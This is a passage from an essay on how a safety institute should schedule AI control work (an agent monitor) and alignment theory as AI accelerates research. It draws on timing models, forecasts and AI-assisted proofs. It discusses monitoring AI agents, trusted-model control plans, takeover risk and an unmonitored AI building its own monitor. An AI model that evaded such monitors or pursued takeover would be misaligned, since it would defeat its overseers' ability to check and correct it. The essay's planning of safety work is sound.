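The highest totals went to agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act as an agent), at 7.35, and to making training and inference more efficient, at 7.09. Among the safety areas, tests for dangerous capabilities came first at 5.93. AI control was next. It aims to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and the institute's monitor belongs to it. Only one capability area, better methods for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), fell below these two, because its experiments use so much computing power. Alignment theory came last of all ten. The institute's theory of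 goals belongs there, and the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

(1.0 × 2.12 + 1.5 × 1.50 + 0.2 × 3.00 + 2.5 × 1.38 + 2.5 × 10.00 + 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 1.88) / 8.6 = 34.76 / 8.6 = 4.04

More than 70 percent of those points come from one factor: theorists need very little computing power, so extra labour ought to help them a great deal. The feedback score of 1.38 holds the total down, because Wehner thinks it is very hard to verify whether a theorist is making progress. If that is wrong and the score should be 7, slightly below the capability average, the feedback term rises from 3.45 to 17.5 and the total becomes 48.81 / 8.6, or about 5.7. That one changed judgement would move alignment theory from last place to just behind AI control.

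The result also depends on adding the factors up, so that a 10 for needing little computing power can make up for a 1.38 on feedback. In practice, unlimited labour may be of little use if nobody can tell which of its results are good. A weighted geometric mean, which gives low scores more influence, puts alignment theory at 2.7 with Wehner's feedback score and 4.3 with a 7, and it ranks last with either score.

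Wehner spent about a week on the model and acknowledges that it is rough. The scores combine Wehner's ratings with those of three AI models, and the weights are also a judgement. The gap between capability and safety remains under some changes to the model. Removing the sabotage factor, which might not matter if AI systems turn out to be honest, narrows the gap from 1.24 points to 0.94.

One critic expects feedback in capability research to get worse because, once agents can handle week-long tasks, the simplest test of an improved agent will take a week. Researchers who work on training efficiency don't have this problem, and those who work on pre-training can use prediction accuracy as a quick substitute. The critic thinks many safety researchers could keep using tasks that take minutes or hours, though some alignment failures may show up only in long tasks. Another reader proposed an eighth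 factor, for research where quantity matters more than quality. Many mediocre ideas for pre-training are almost useless, but people who build a monitor can use thousands of mediocre examples of agents misbehaving. Wehner agreed that this would favour AI control.

Both comments help the monitor more than the theory. The theory's place depends mostly on whether 1.38 is still a fair score for feedback.

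### What AI mathematics changes

Geoffrey Irving thinks that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that began in 2026 with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment research group. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving argued that proofs provide a purely verifiable reward. An AI system can propose a theorem about a simplified model of an alignment method, try to prove it, and learn from whether the proof is correct. Irving also said that AI companies do hardly any theory, so speeding it up would add research they aren't already producing. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has backed this view with $108 million for Resolution, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. The second condition suggests that automated theory may sometimes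 need a lot of computing power.

Results in mathematics from 2026 support Irving's argument. In July, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Mathematicians had verified it by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). An early version of OpenAI's Astra model then solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each (Willison, 2026). OpenAI published the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Willison adds that OpenAI did not report how many other problems the model had failed on, so a planner can't work out the odds that it would solve any particular conjecture.

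On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with Anthropic's Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, more than any group of people could have read in a day, but software could check it without human readers. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

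Some alignment theory is close to this kind of mathematics. For example, researchers use complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to compute, to ask whether a weak judge can reach the truth by listening to two powerful AI systems debate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* lists several results in the same field among Astra's ten, including new lower bounds on the resources certain calculations require. Resolution reports that one line of alignment research has been producing conjectures in complexity theory that outside mathematicians might be able to solve. A feedback score of 7 looks reasonable for work like this.

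But a computer can only check the statement it is given. According to a lecture on *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, the one thing a proof checker cannot guarantee is that the formal statement means what the mathematician meant. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for translating written proofs into Lean that has the same limit. Lean can certify that the formal proof is valid, but no algorithm can decide in general whether it matches the original, so the system needs a judge to compare the two.

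Alignment theorists face a harder version of this problem, because they often don't know what the statement should be. Suppose the institute decided that a system has a goal whenever its behaviour maximizes some quantity. Lean could check any number of theorems about such goals. But a parked car maximizes the time it spends parked, so nearly everything would have a goal under this definition, and the theorems would not help an engineer who wants to know what an AI system is trying to achieve. *VALG* (2026), on an AI system for machine-learning theory, notes that theorem-proving agents generally take their target as fixed. They do not decide whether a revised version of the problem would still answer the original research question.

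Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half, but most research doesn't start with an agreed question. In its summary of First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, Anthropic (2026) notes the creators' point that most modern research consists of working out what the question is. Resolution is optimistic about theory, but it suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it says that AI does not yet have the research judgement of the best people.

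The essay *Agent foundations* describes the field as neither really mathematics nor really science. Mathematicians ask only that a theorem follow from its axioms, which need not describe anything real, while scientists test a theory against observations. A theory of goals has to follow from its axioms and also describe real AI systems, including some that nobody has built yet. A single feedback score for alignment theory therefore combines two tasks with very different feedback. The score for proving a statement that has already been chosen might now be 7 or higher, while Wehner's 1.38 may still be about right for choosing the statement.

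### A theorem from agent foundations

AI has already produced at least one substantial result in agent foundations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when two agents that model the same world can translate each other's concepts. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain what it observes. For example, a room's temperature explains why two thermometers in it give similar readings. Two agents may predict the readings equally well but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell found conditions that guarantee a translation. An AI system's goals are presumably about things in its own model of the world, so the institute's theory would probably need something similar.

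A latent is "natural" for two observations *X* and *Y* if it meets two conditions. Once you know the latent, learning one observation gives you no further information about the other, and you can learn as much about the latent from either observation alone as from both together. A latent may be stochastic (partly random) or deterministic. In an earlier post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, the pair announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". Two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, later found an invalid step that made the proof fail.

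In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with leading AI models, David Lorell published a new proof in Lean. It establishes that there is a constant *C* such that, for any *X* and *Y* with finitely many values, some deterministic latent *D* satisfies

I(*X*;*Y*|*D*) + H(*D*|*X*) + H(*D*|*Y*) ≤ *C* × [I(*X*;*Y*|*V*) + I(*V*;*X*|*Y*) + I(*V*;*Y*|*X*)]

for every stochastic latent *V*. The term I(*X*;*Y*|*V*) measures how much *X* and *Y* still tell you about each other once you know *V*, and H(*D*|*X*) measures how uncertain you are about *D* once you know *X*. Each side adds up the ways in which a latent falls short of being natural, and a perfect one scores zero. So if a good stochastic latent exists, there is a deterministic one that is at most *C* times worse.

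Lorell's proof gave *C* = 1771, which is too large to be of much practical use. Other people then used AI models to reduce it to 698, then 96, then below 7. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but one of them showed by computer calculation that *C* must be greater than 2. Earlier in 2026, Lorell's research partner had reported in *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* that language models had sped up coding dramatically but were almost always useless for anything new in theory, an assessment that is now out of date for proofs.

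People still did the work that a proof checker can't do. Wentworth and Lorell had chosen the statement to prove more than a year before. One reader had separately written the conjecture in Lean without AI and could confirm that the new proof settled that version too, which is strong evidence that the theorem means what people think it means. Another reader used GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observations, and was happy with the formal statement after looking it over. The proof was valid, so Lean accepted it, but the reader then noticed that the statement covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended and had to start on a second proof.

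Researchers have also learned less from the proof than they might have from a human one. Lorell considered it too ugly to write out in prose, and wants a simpler proof that people can understand. The reader who extended the theorem enjoyed the challenge but doubted the problem was very important to the wider agenda. When proofs are easy to produce, researchers can be drawn towards problems they can state precisely, whether or not those are the problems the agenda most needs solved.

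### From the parts to the whole project

Because AI speeds up some parts of a project more than others, the director has to estimate the effect on the whole. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and does not affect the rest. If the project used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *p* and the other part now takes *p*/*k*, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

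Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If 60 percent of a project runs ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60 percent took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times faster. The formula also explains how Lorell's partner could report dramatically faster coding without dramatically faster research. If coding had been a fifth of their work and became ten times faster, their work as a whole would have gone only about 1.2 times faster.

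To sort the institute's projects, the director can divide each one into parts, ask how to judge the results of each part, and use the answers to guess *p* and *k*. Most of the monitor is engineering that the staff can test on examples of good and bad behaviour. If 80 percent of it runs ten times faster, the speed-up is about 3.6, and a one-year project takes less than four months. For the theory, proofs, code and literature searches might make up 60 percent of the work, and finding the right definitions the other 40. These shares are guesses, but they give the theory a speed-up, *s*, of 2.2.

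To finish in time, the theorists would need twice the speed-up of capability research, or 3.8 if METR's estimate of 1.9 held for the whole field. With a speed-up of 2.2, the theory would take a little over nine years, and the institute would have a little over five. The theorists would get 57 percent of the way, only slightly further than the 50 percent they would have reached without AI. Instant proofs would bring them to 66 percent. But if proofs stayed at ten times the old speed and the search for definitions only doubled in speed, their overall speed-up *s* would be about 3.8, and they would finish just in time.

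AI may help with definitions indirectly, because a theorist who can get a proof or a counterexample overnight can try many more definitions and drop the bad ones sooner. *VALG* describes a project in which formalizing machine-learning theory in Lean exposed assumptions that standard presentations had left unstated. Similarly, a researcher working on natural latents hoped to prove a neater version of the theorem, but Claude Opus 5 produced a simple counterexample and suggested a weaker version that might survive. The researcher agreed that the neater version was false and was already looking at a weaker one.

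However, the formula leaves out the time people need to read and check what AI produces. If checking took a tenth as long as the original project, the speed-up would fall from 3.8 to 2.8, and the theorists would run out of time with about a quarter of the theory unfinished.

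## Choosing what to do now and what to postpone

The institute's staff could build their monitor in a year if they started now, or in less than four months once AI speeds up most of the engineering, according to the rough guesses above. That is a reason to wait, but agents are already at work and will operate without the monitor until somebody builds it. Most projects on the director's list involve a similar trade-off between doing the work with less effort later and getting results earlier. Researchers were discussing this trade-off long before AI could do any research.

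### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work against threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may later learn that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. The work might also have been easier later, with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

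He also described four effects that favour starting early. Course setting matters because people heading in the wrong direction waste less effort if they turn sooner. Self-improvement, such as training or better management, brings benefits for longer the earlier it happens. Growth means using labour now to get more of it later, for example by recruiting people who will recruit others. Serial depth matters when a project's steps must follow one another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of covered a couple of years at most.

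He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most specific research for later. He was planning for 25 to 35 years, based on a survey in which AI experts gave 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. Respondents among the top 100 AI researchers gave a median of 2050. A planner who takes OpenAI's 2028 goal seriously has to weigh the same effects again.

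Recruiting loses the most value when there is less time for growth to compound. If a movement grows by 20 percent a year, an hour spent recruiting becomes about 95 hours of work after 25 years, but only two and a half after five. Those hours will also be worth less if agents can do the same tasks for a few dollars. The value of self-improvement now depends on how long it takes. A four-year doctorate leaves little time to use what it teaches, while a month spent learning to direct agents can prove useful within the year. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, suggests using AI even before it seems immediately useful, because people who do so learn sooner how to automate their work.

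Choosing good research directions becomes more valuable, as long as it happens soon, because a bad choice by a team that directs a thousand agents wastes far more work than the same choice by a small team alone. The number of steps that must be done in sequence still matters wherever AI can't shorten each step. Agents can try many methods at once, but they can't begin a step that depends on a training run with two months left, or on a definition that people still dispute. An agenda with many such steps has to start early, even if AI will do most of the work between them.

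Nearsightedness is in one way a weaker reason to postpone work now, because researchers can study the kind of agents they worry about and have less reason to fear that they are working on an imaginary problem. But another part of the argument, the prospect of better tools, is a much stronger reason to wait than it was in 2014, at least for work that AI will speed up.

Ord's colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015) also challenged his advice, arguing in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that uncertainty about when the danger will come favours doing more specific research early. If it comes late, many people will have had time to work on it, but if it comes early, only those working now can help. He also expected diminishing returns, and modelled the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty as rising with the logarithm of the total effort. Under this model, an extra researcher-year raises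 that chance ten times as much for a problem that will get 20 researcher-years as for one that will get 200. Cheap AI labour widens this difference, because a problem that can wait for it may get thousands of researcher-years, while one that arises sooner will get only the work people do themselves.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built the kind of quantitative timing model that Ord had hoped for. Their model is for funders who want artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to go well. They tentatively concluded that these funders, who were then spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year, should together spend at least 5 percent, and in some cases up to 35 percent. In most cases, though, the best schedule did only 5 to 15 percent better than spending just the interest, far less than the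 factors of ten that Ord suggested for labour. One likely reason is that money, unlike a researcher's time, can be saved and later spent on whatever labour is most useful.

### Jenner's case for leaving work to AI

By spring 2024, Erik Jenner, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, worried that he was doing his research at the wrong time. He worked on interpretability and on detecting when a model reaches an answer through an unusual internal process. He suspected that future AI could do a lot of this work, and that people might not strictly need the results to use that AI safely. If both were true, he thought, it would be better to wait until AI could make the work much faster.

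The argument fails if either condition is false, and Jenner used this to identify two kinds of work worth doing now. One is developing dependable techniques for using the first research-automating systems safely. His example was control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if an AI system tried to get round them. The other is work that early AI won't help with much but that people will need to align later systems. Ideally, this work would also let AI do more afterwards. For example, AI might be poor at deciding what counts as a good explanation of a model's behaviour, but once people have a sound definition, AI could safely search for explanations that fit it.

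On this view, neither of the institute's projects should obviously be postponed. AI will speed up work on the monitor, but people need the monitor to use AI agents safely. The theory of goals depends on definitions, which AI is slow to improve. The argument supports postponing only one part of the theory programme, the long proofs that follow once the theorists have chosen a definition.

Forethought similarly expects some current work to become obsolete soon, and suggests that people do other things when they can wait and have that work done cheaply later. But it also says that software that improves today's models at some task may be worth building if it helps during a critical period or produces data that speeds up later work, even if the software is useless with the next generation of models.

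One of Jenner's own reservations was that researchers find it hard to develop concepts or agendas without doing any experiments, so they may need to do some now that AI could do more easily later. They would probably choose different experiments, and a different number of them, than if the experiments were the main product. Another researcher suggested that doing the work by hand might give people useful intuitions for automating it, and Jenner agreed, with the same qualification.

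Jenner's later experience supports this reservation. He has since joined Google DeepMind's safety team, and he published a list of his research mistakes from the previous two years. One was doing purely theoretical work without collaborators or good mentorship, when he had about two and a half years of research experience. He now thinks such work fails unless the researcher has strong collaborators, good feedback from experiments, or a lot of experience. An institute that hired three new graduates to think about goals and left all the experiments to future AI would take a large risk.

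Another mistake on the list was not working on control. He was convinced of its value early on, but assumed that everyone else would be too and that the field would soon have plenty of people. Ord's point that others might do the work anyway is a fair reason to postpone a project only if somebody checks whether they are doing it.

Jenner also didn't trust his forecasts of which research AI would automate first. He therefore suggested a mix of projects not extremely different from the one researchers would choose if they ignored automation, but shifted somewhat towards work that AI will be slow to take over. Events in 2026 have borne out his caution. In a March planning note, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) forecast that AI would do nearly all well-specified engineering for alignment within six to twelve months. Africa tentatively expected well-specified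 mathematics to take another six to twelve months, so funders of theory would need human researchers for longer. If anything, mathematics came first. In October, OpenAI's agents, working alone, still failed at most day-long research tasks, and by November AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Africa also predicted that turning a vague worry into a precise question would go only about twice as fast with AI, with no great jump within 18 months. That fits what happened with natural latents, where people still had to choose the statement and notice when a formal version failed to capture the intended idea. Three of the five research agendas discussed in the note still lacked the right precise questions. The note advises funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out specified tasks and to back senior researchers with good judgement and the infrastructure they need.

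### Five researchers and two projects

To illustrate Jenner's argument, suppose five researchers have an engineering project and a conceptual project, each of which would take ten researcher-years today. With the better AI available in two years, the engineering project would take one researcher-year in total and the conceptual project would take eight.

If a team of five does the engineering project first, it takes them two years. The conceptual project then takes 8 person-years, or 1.6 years for the team, so they finish both after 3.6 years. If they do the conceptual project first, it also takes two years, but the engineering then takes only 1 person-year, or 0.2 years for the team, so they finish both after 2.2 years.

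The order matters because AI makes some of today's work much easier to replace. If AI will make a kind of work *k* times faster, a researcher-year spent on it now saves only 1/*k* researcher-years later. In the example, a researcher-year saves 0.1 researcher-years later if spent on engineering and 0.8 if spent on conceptual work. With the earlier guesses for the institute, the figures are much closer, at 0.28 for the monitor and 0.45 for the theory. The differences are larger within the theory project, where a year spent on proofs that AI will do ten times faster saves 0.1 years, while a year spent on definitions saves a full year if AI doesn't speed them up. The director will therefore gain more by sorting the parts of each project than by ranking whole projects.

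The researchers might be wrong about what AI will do. The table gives the total time for four ways of spending the first two years. In the "backwards" column, AI cuts the conceptual project to one researcher-year and the engineering to eight.

| First two years | Forecast right | Forecast backwards | AI does not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering only | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 4 years |
| Conceptual work only | 2.2 years | 3.6 years | 4 years |
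| Half of each | 2.9 years | 2.9 years | 4 years |
| Neither | 3.8 years | 3.8 years | 6 years |

Starting with the conceptual project loses no time if AI stalls, because the team has to do all 20 researcher-years by hand in either order. The danger is that AI speeds up conceptual work more than engineering. If the team's forecast is either right or backwards, starting with conceptual work is faster on average whenever the team is more than 50 percent sure of the forecast. A team that can't risk taking 3.6 years might still divide its time between the projects and accept 2.9. Conceptual work doesn't have to be entirely unaffected by AI for this order to be faster. If AI halves the labor it requires, as Africa expects, starting with engineering takes 3 years and starting with conceptual work takes 2.2.

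The conclusion changes if the engineering project is a monitor that the team needs before it can use the new AI safely. If the researchers do the conceptual work first, they can't use the new AI when it arrives after two years. They have to build the monitor without its help, and they finish after four years. If they build the monitor first, they can use the AI for the conceptual work and finish after 3.6 years. They could still finish in 2.2 years by doing the conceptual work first and then letting the unmonitored AI build its own monitor, a shortcut that a team under time pressure might take.

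The team may not need the whole monitor, though. If four researcher-years are enough to build a basic version that makes the new AI safe to use, the team can finish it in 0.8 years and spend the other 1.2 years completing 60 percent of the conceptual project. The remaining conceptual work then takes 3.2 researcher-years and the remaining engineering 0.6, so the team finishes both projects in about 2.8 years in total. This is the best safe plan of the three, which suggests doing only as much early engineering as is needed to use AI safely.

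Engineering could also come first because it could speed up later conceptual work, as Carlsmith hopes automated experiments will, but safety is the better argument for that order. In the example, early engineering would have to cut the later conceptual project from eight researcher-years to one just to match the 2.2 years of the conceptual-first plan.

### When doing nothing pays

Waiting without doing anything else was the slowest plan in the example if the forecast was right, and much the slowest if AI didn't improve. Yet there are cases in which people finish sooner by waiting. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, described one in a half-joking paper from an astronomical observatory in Arizona. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. If a calculation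 would take *N* months on today's computer, and the astronomers wait *s* months before they buy one, they will finish after

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/18) months

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, astronomers with a calculation that would take 40 months on today's computer could wait two years, buy a faster computer and still finish at about the same time as if they had started at once. For a calculation that would take *N* months today, the best waiting time is 26 × ln(*N*/26) months, where 26 is roughly 18/ln 2. Any calculation that would take less than 26 months should start immediately. For one that would take 41.2 months, the astronomers should wait a year. They will then finish 38 months from now, about three months sooner than if they had not waited.

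This works because they run the whole calculation on the computer they bought at the start, which never gets any faster. A research team that starts today can switch to a better AI model whenever one comes out. Suppose the astronomers could do the same, with free upgrades all the time. They would then finish after

26 × ln(2^(*s*/18) + *N*/26) months

which is always shortest when *s* is zero. The 41.2-month calculation would take about 25 months if they started at once and 30 if they waited a year. So waiting no longer makes the project finish sooner, but a free year costs only about five months of delay. Whether that is a good bargain depends on what else the staff could do with the year. The case for postponing research that AI will speed up therefore rests on having something better to do now.

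Some research commitments do resemble the old computer. Jenner also regretted the time he spent on a polished software library, because it drew him towards experiments that suited it. A large benchmark designed around the weaknesses of one generation of models could have the same effect. If a team can't easily revise a library or benchmark later, it may do better to wait before building it, even if it has nothing else to do.

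Anyone who waits is also betting that the tools will keep improving. *Simulations* (2012), which applies the same waiting rule to scientific computing, adds that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. The same is true of METR's trend in time horizons. Staff who spend the wait on conceptual work they would have had to do anyway lose little when a trend fails.

### A test for any project

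The director can turn these considerations into five questions about each project. How long would it take now? How long will it take with better AI? When will people need the result? What else depends on it? What would the staff learn by doing it by hand? The table gives answers for the monitor, for two parts of the theory, and for a fourth project, in which the staff would repeat 40 published experiments on current models to see which results still hold. The times are guesses, and those for the monitor and the theory are based on the earlier estimates.

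| | Monitor | Definitions | Long proofs | Repeating 40 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time now | 1 year | 8 years | 12 years | 2 years |
| Time with better AI | Under 4 months | 4 to 8 years | About 1 year | 1 month |
| When people need it | Now | Within 5 years | Within 5 years | In 3 years |
| What depends on it | Safe use of agents | The proofs | Checks on later AI systems | Little else |
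| What staff learn by hand | Which alarms people ignore | Which definitions fail | Little | Which results are fragile |
| Decision | Start now | Start now | Leave mostly to AI | Repeat five, leave the rest |

To find out how long a project can wait, the director subtracts the time it will take with better AI from the time left until people need the results. The experiments can wait almost three years. The long proofs could wait about four if the definitions were ready, though the theorists will want some short proofs sooner to test candidate definitions. Work on the definitions can wait a year at most, and on the slower estimate it should have started three years ago. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes a related point that some work has to start now even if it is useful mainly when advanced AI takes a long time to arrive, because delaying it has downsides.

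A project can be worth choosing even if it will probably finish too late. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* makes this case for a researcher who is convinced that catastrophe is likely soon and that no quick project can reduce the danger. That researcher should still choose the long project, however unlikely it is to be finished in time, because by assumption the quick ones achieve nothing. The post's author doesn't share that conviction, and a commenter replied that nobody could justify it when people had barely tried the quick approaches. The institute has good reason to think a monitor would help, so the argument doesn't justify neglecting one. But it does mean that the director shouldn't reject the definitions just because they will probably come late.

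How much of a postponed project to do now depends on how much the staff would learn by doing it themselves. After repeating five of the experiments, they would know where the published instructions are vague and which results change with small details, and could tell agents what to look out for in the other 35. They would learn much less from the sixth experiment than from the first.

The estimates of how long work will take with better AI will go out of date fastest. Africa's forecast for mathematics was out of date after about eight months. The director should therefore revise the estimates at least twice a year, and whenever a new model does something the staff had expected to do themselves.

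## Setting the mix when AI timelines are uncertain

The schedule for the definitions and proofs assumed that people will need the theory within five years. If AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, the theorists have about 13 months, and if that takes until the end of 2045, they have 19 years. Some well-informed people lean towards the early end of this range and others towards the late end, so the director has to divide the staff without knowing how long the theorists have.

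### How far apart the forecasts are

The latest dates come from a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, whose spring 2026 answers are reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel answered questions about a demanding form of artificial general intelligence, a commercial AI system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful desk work, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, said 2047.

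In November several people published much earlier dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said most of a decade, but the results in mathematics changed his mind. He thinks the ability to grind through well-defined problems will matter even more in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a change improves training.

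The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. METR's report on Anthropic influenced them most. They read it as implying that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at under 4 percent.

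In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was most doubtful about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that years of progress fit into months. He thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep finding improvements on that scale with a fixed supply of computing power and data. Ord's forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* is the widest, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from three years to a hundred.

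| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world and doubles the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040, with about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
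| Expert panel | AI better than most professionals at nearly all desk work | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. An AI system could take over AI research years before it could do the work of every lawyer and accountant, so someone could accept both the first row and the last. The institute's deadline is closest to the milestone in the first row, so the panel's 2050 is a poor estimate of that deadline.

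The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert expected the longest METR time horizon at 80 percent reliability to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

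One problem with the early forecasts is that they change a great deal. Three AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them then moved theirs earlier again (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, 2026). Another is that Lifland and colleagues assume nobody slows down on purpose, while urging companies to slow down. Anyone who expects that urging to have some success should put a lower probability on 2027 than they do.

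Ord advises against trying to pick which timeline is right. He points out that even Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters and a leading believer in short timelines, has held a very broad distribution. Before the November update, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for the arrival of AI that matches top experts at almost everything, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. A director who planned for 2028 because it was the most likely year would probably have planned for the wrong year, even if the forecast was right.

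### Why short timelines might count for more

How to divide the staff depends on how likely each timeline is and how much good the same work would do if that timeline turned out to be true. Forecasters and funders call the second factor leverage. If the two timelines are equally likely, and a year of the institute's work would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points on the short one and one point on the long one, the short timeline deserves twice the attention.

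People usually give two reasons for thinking that short timelines have more leverage. Short timelines are more neglected, as Cotton-Barratt argued, because fewer people will have had time to help. They are also riskier, so there is more risk that people can remove. The risk is higher because many plans for controlling powerful AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones, and those plans work badly if capabilities jump so fast that the trusted models are far behind.

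A team formed to meet a 2027 deadline can move on to other problems if advanced AI hasn't arrived by then, but a team with a ten-year plan has little to offer if it arrives next year.

Forethought accepts most of this but thinks it leaves out a lot. On a longer timeline, the people who work on AI risk have time to recruit, save money and learn what the problem really is. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it about two to six times as large. But governments would also have time to notice the risk, which might leave less for others to do.

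The more original part of Forethought's argument is about what people gain by preventing a takeover, meaning an outcome in which AI systems seize control from humanity. It treats the benefit of safety work as a product:

benefit = (fall in the chance of an AI takeover) × (value of the future without a takeover)

Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator or an engineered pandemic then ruins the future anyway, and those dangers may also depend on when AI arrives. Most discussions of leverage cover only how much work can reduce the risk of takeover.

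### What the future is worth on three timelines

Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely does it, in a world much like the present one. The progress that follows is fast and comes mostly from better software. The safety field has plenty of money but can't spend most of it in time.

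If full automation takes until 2035, the United States will probably still lead, though China could well be ahead, and newer companies may have displaced today's leaders. Governments and businesses will have had years to get used to AI like today's, and progress after automation will be slower than if it had come sooner. If automation takes until 2045, the two countries are equally likely to lead. Progress afterwards will be slower still, which might give people time to use a lot of human-level AI labour before anything more powerful exists.

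Two contributors to the research note valued each future by estimating the chances that four things go right in turn, assuming no AI takeover. Each cell gives both estimates.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group gains control of nearly everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
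| People reflect well and manage to cooperate | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| **Product** | **0.21, 0.044** | **0.27, 0.068** | **0.14, 0.043** |

For the top row, the first estimator gives China a 10 percent chance of gaining a decisive lead over every rival on the 2027 timeline, and a 50 percent chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. The estimator gives the United States an 85 percent chance of gaining that lead, and a 22 percent risk of a coup if it does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24 percent, which leaves a 76 percent chance of avoiding both outcomes. By 2045, the estimated risk of an American coup falls to 7 percent, but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 50 percent, and the two changes roughly cancel out.

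The two estimators disagree by a factor of three to five about how good the future will be, but a planner only needs the ratios between timelines. Both put the value of the future highest for 2035. It is 29 percent higher than for 2027 on the first estimate and 54 percent higher on the second. Compared with 2045, it is 93 and 58 percent higher. (The first of these is probably a slip. The four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 that Forethought reports, and the gap would then be about 75 percent.)

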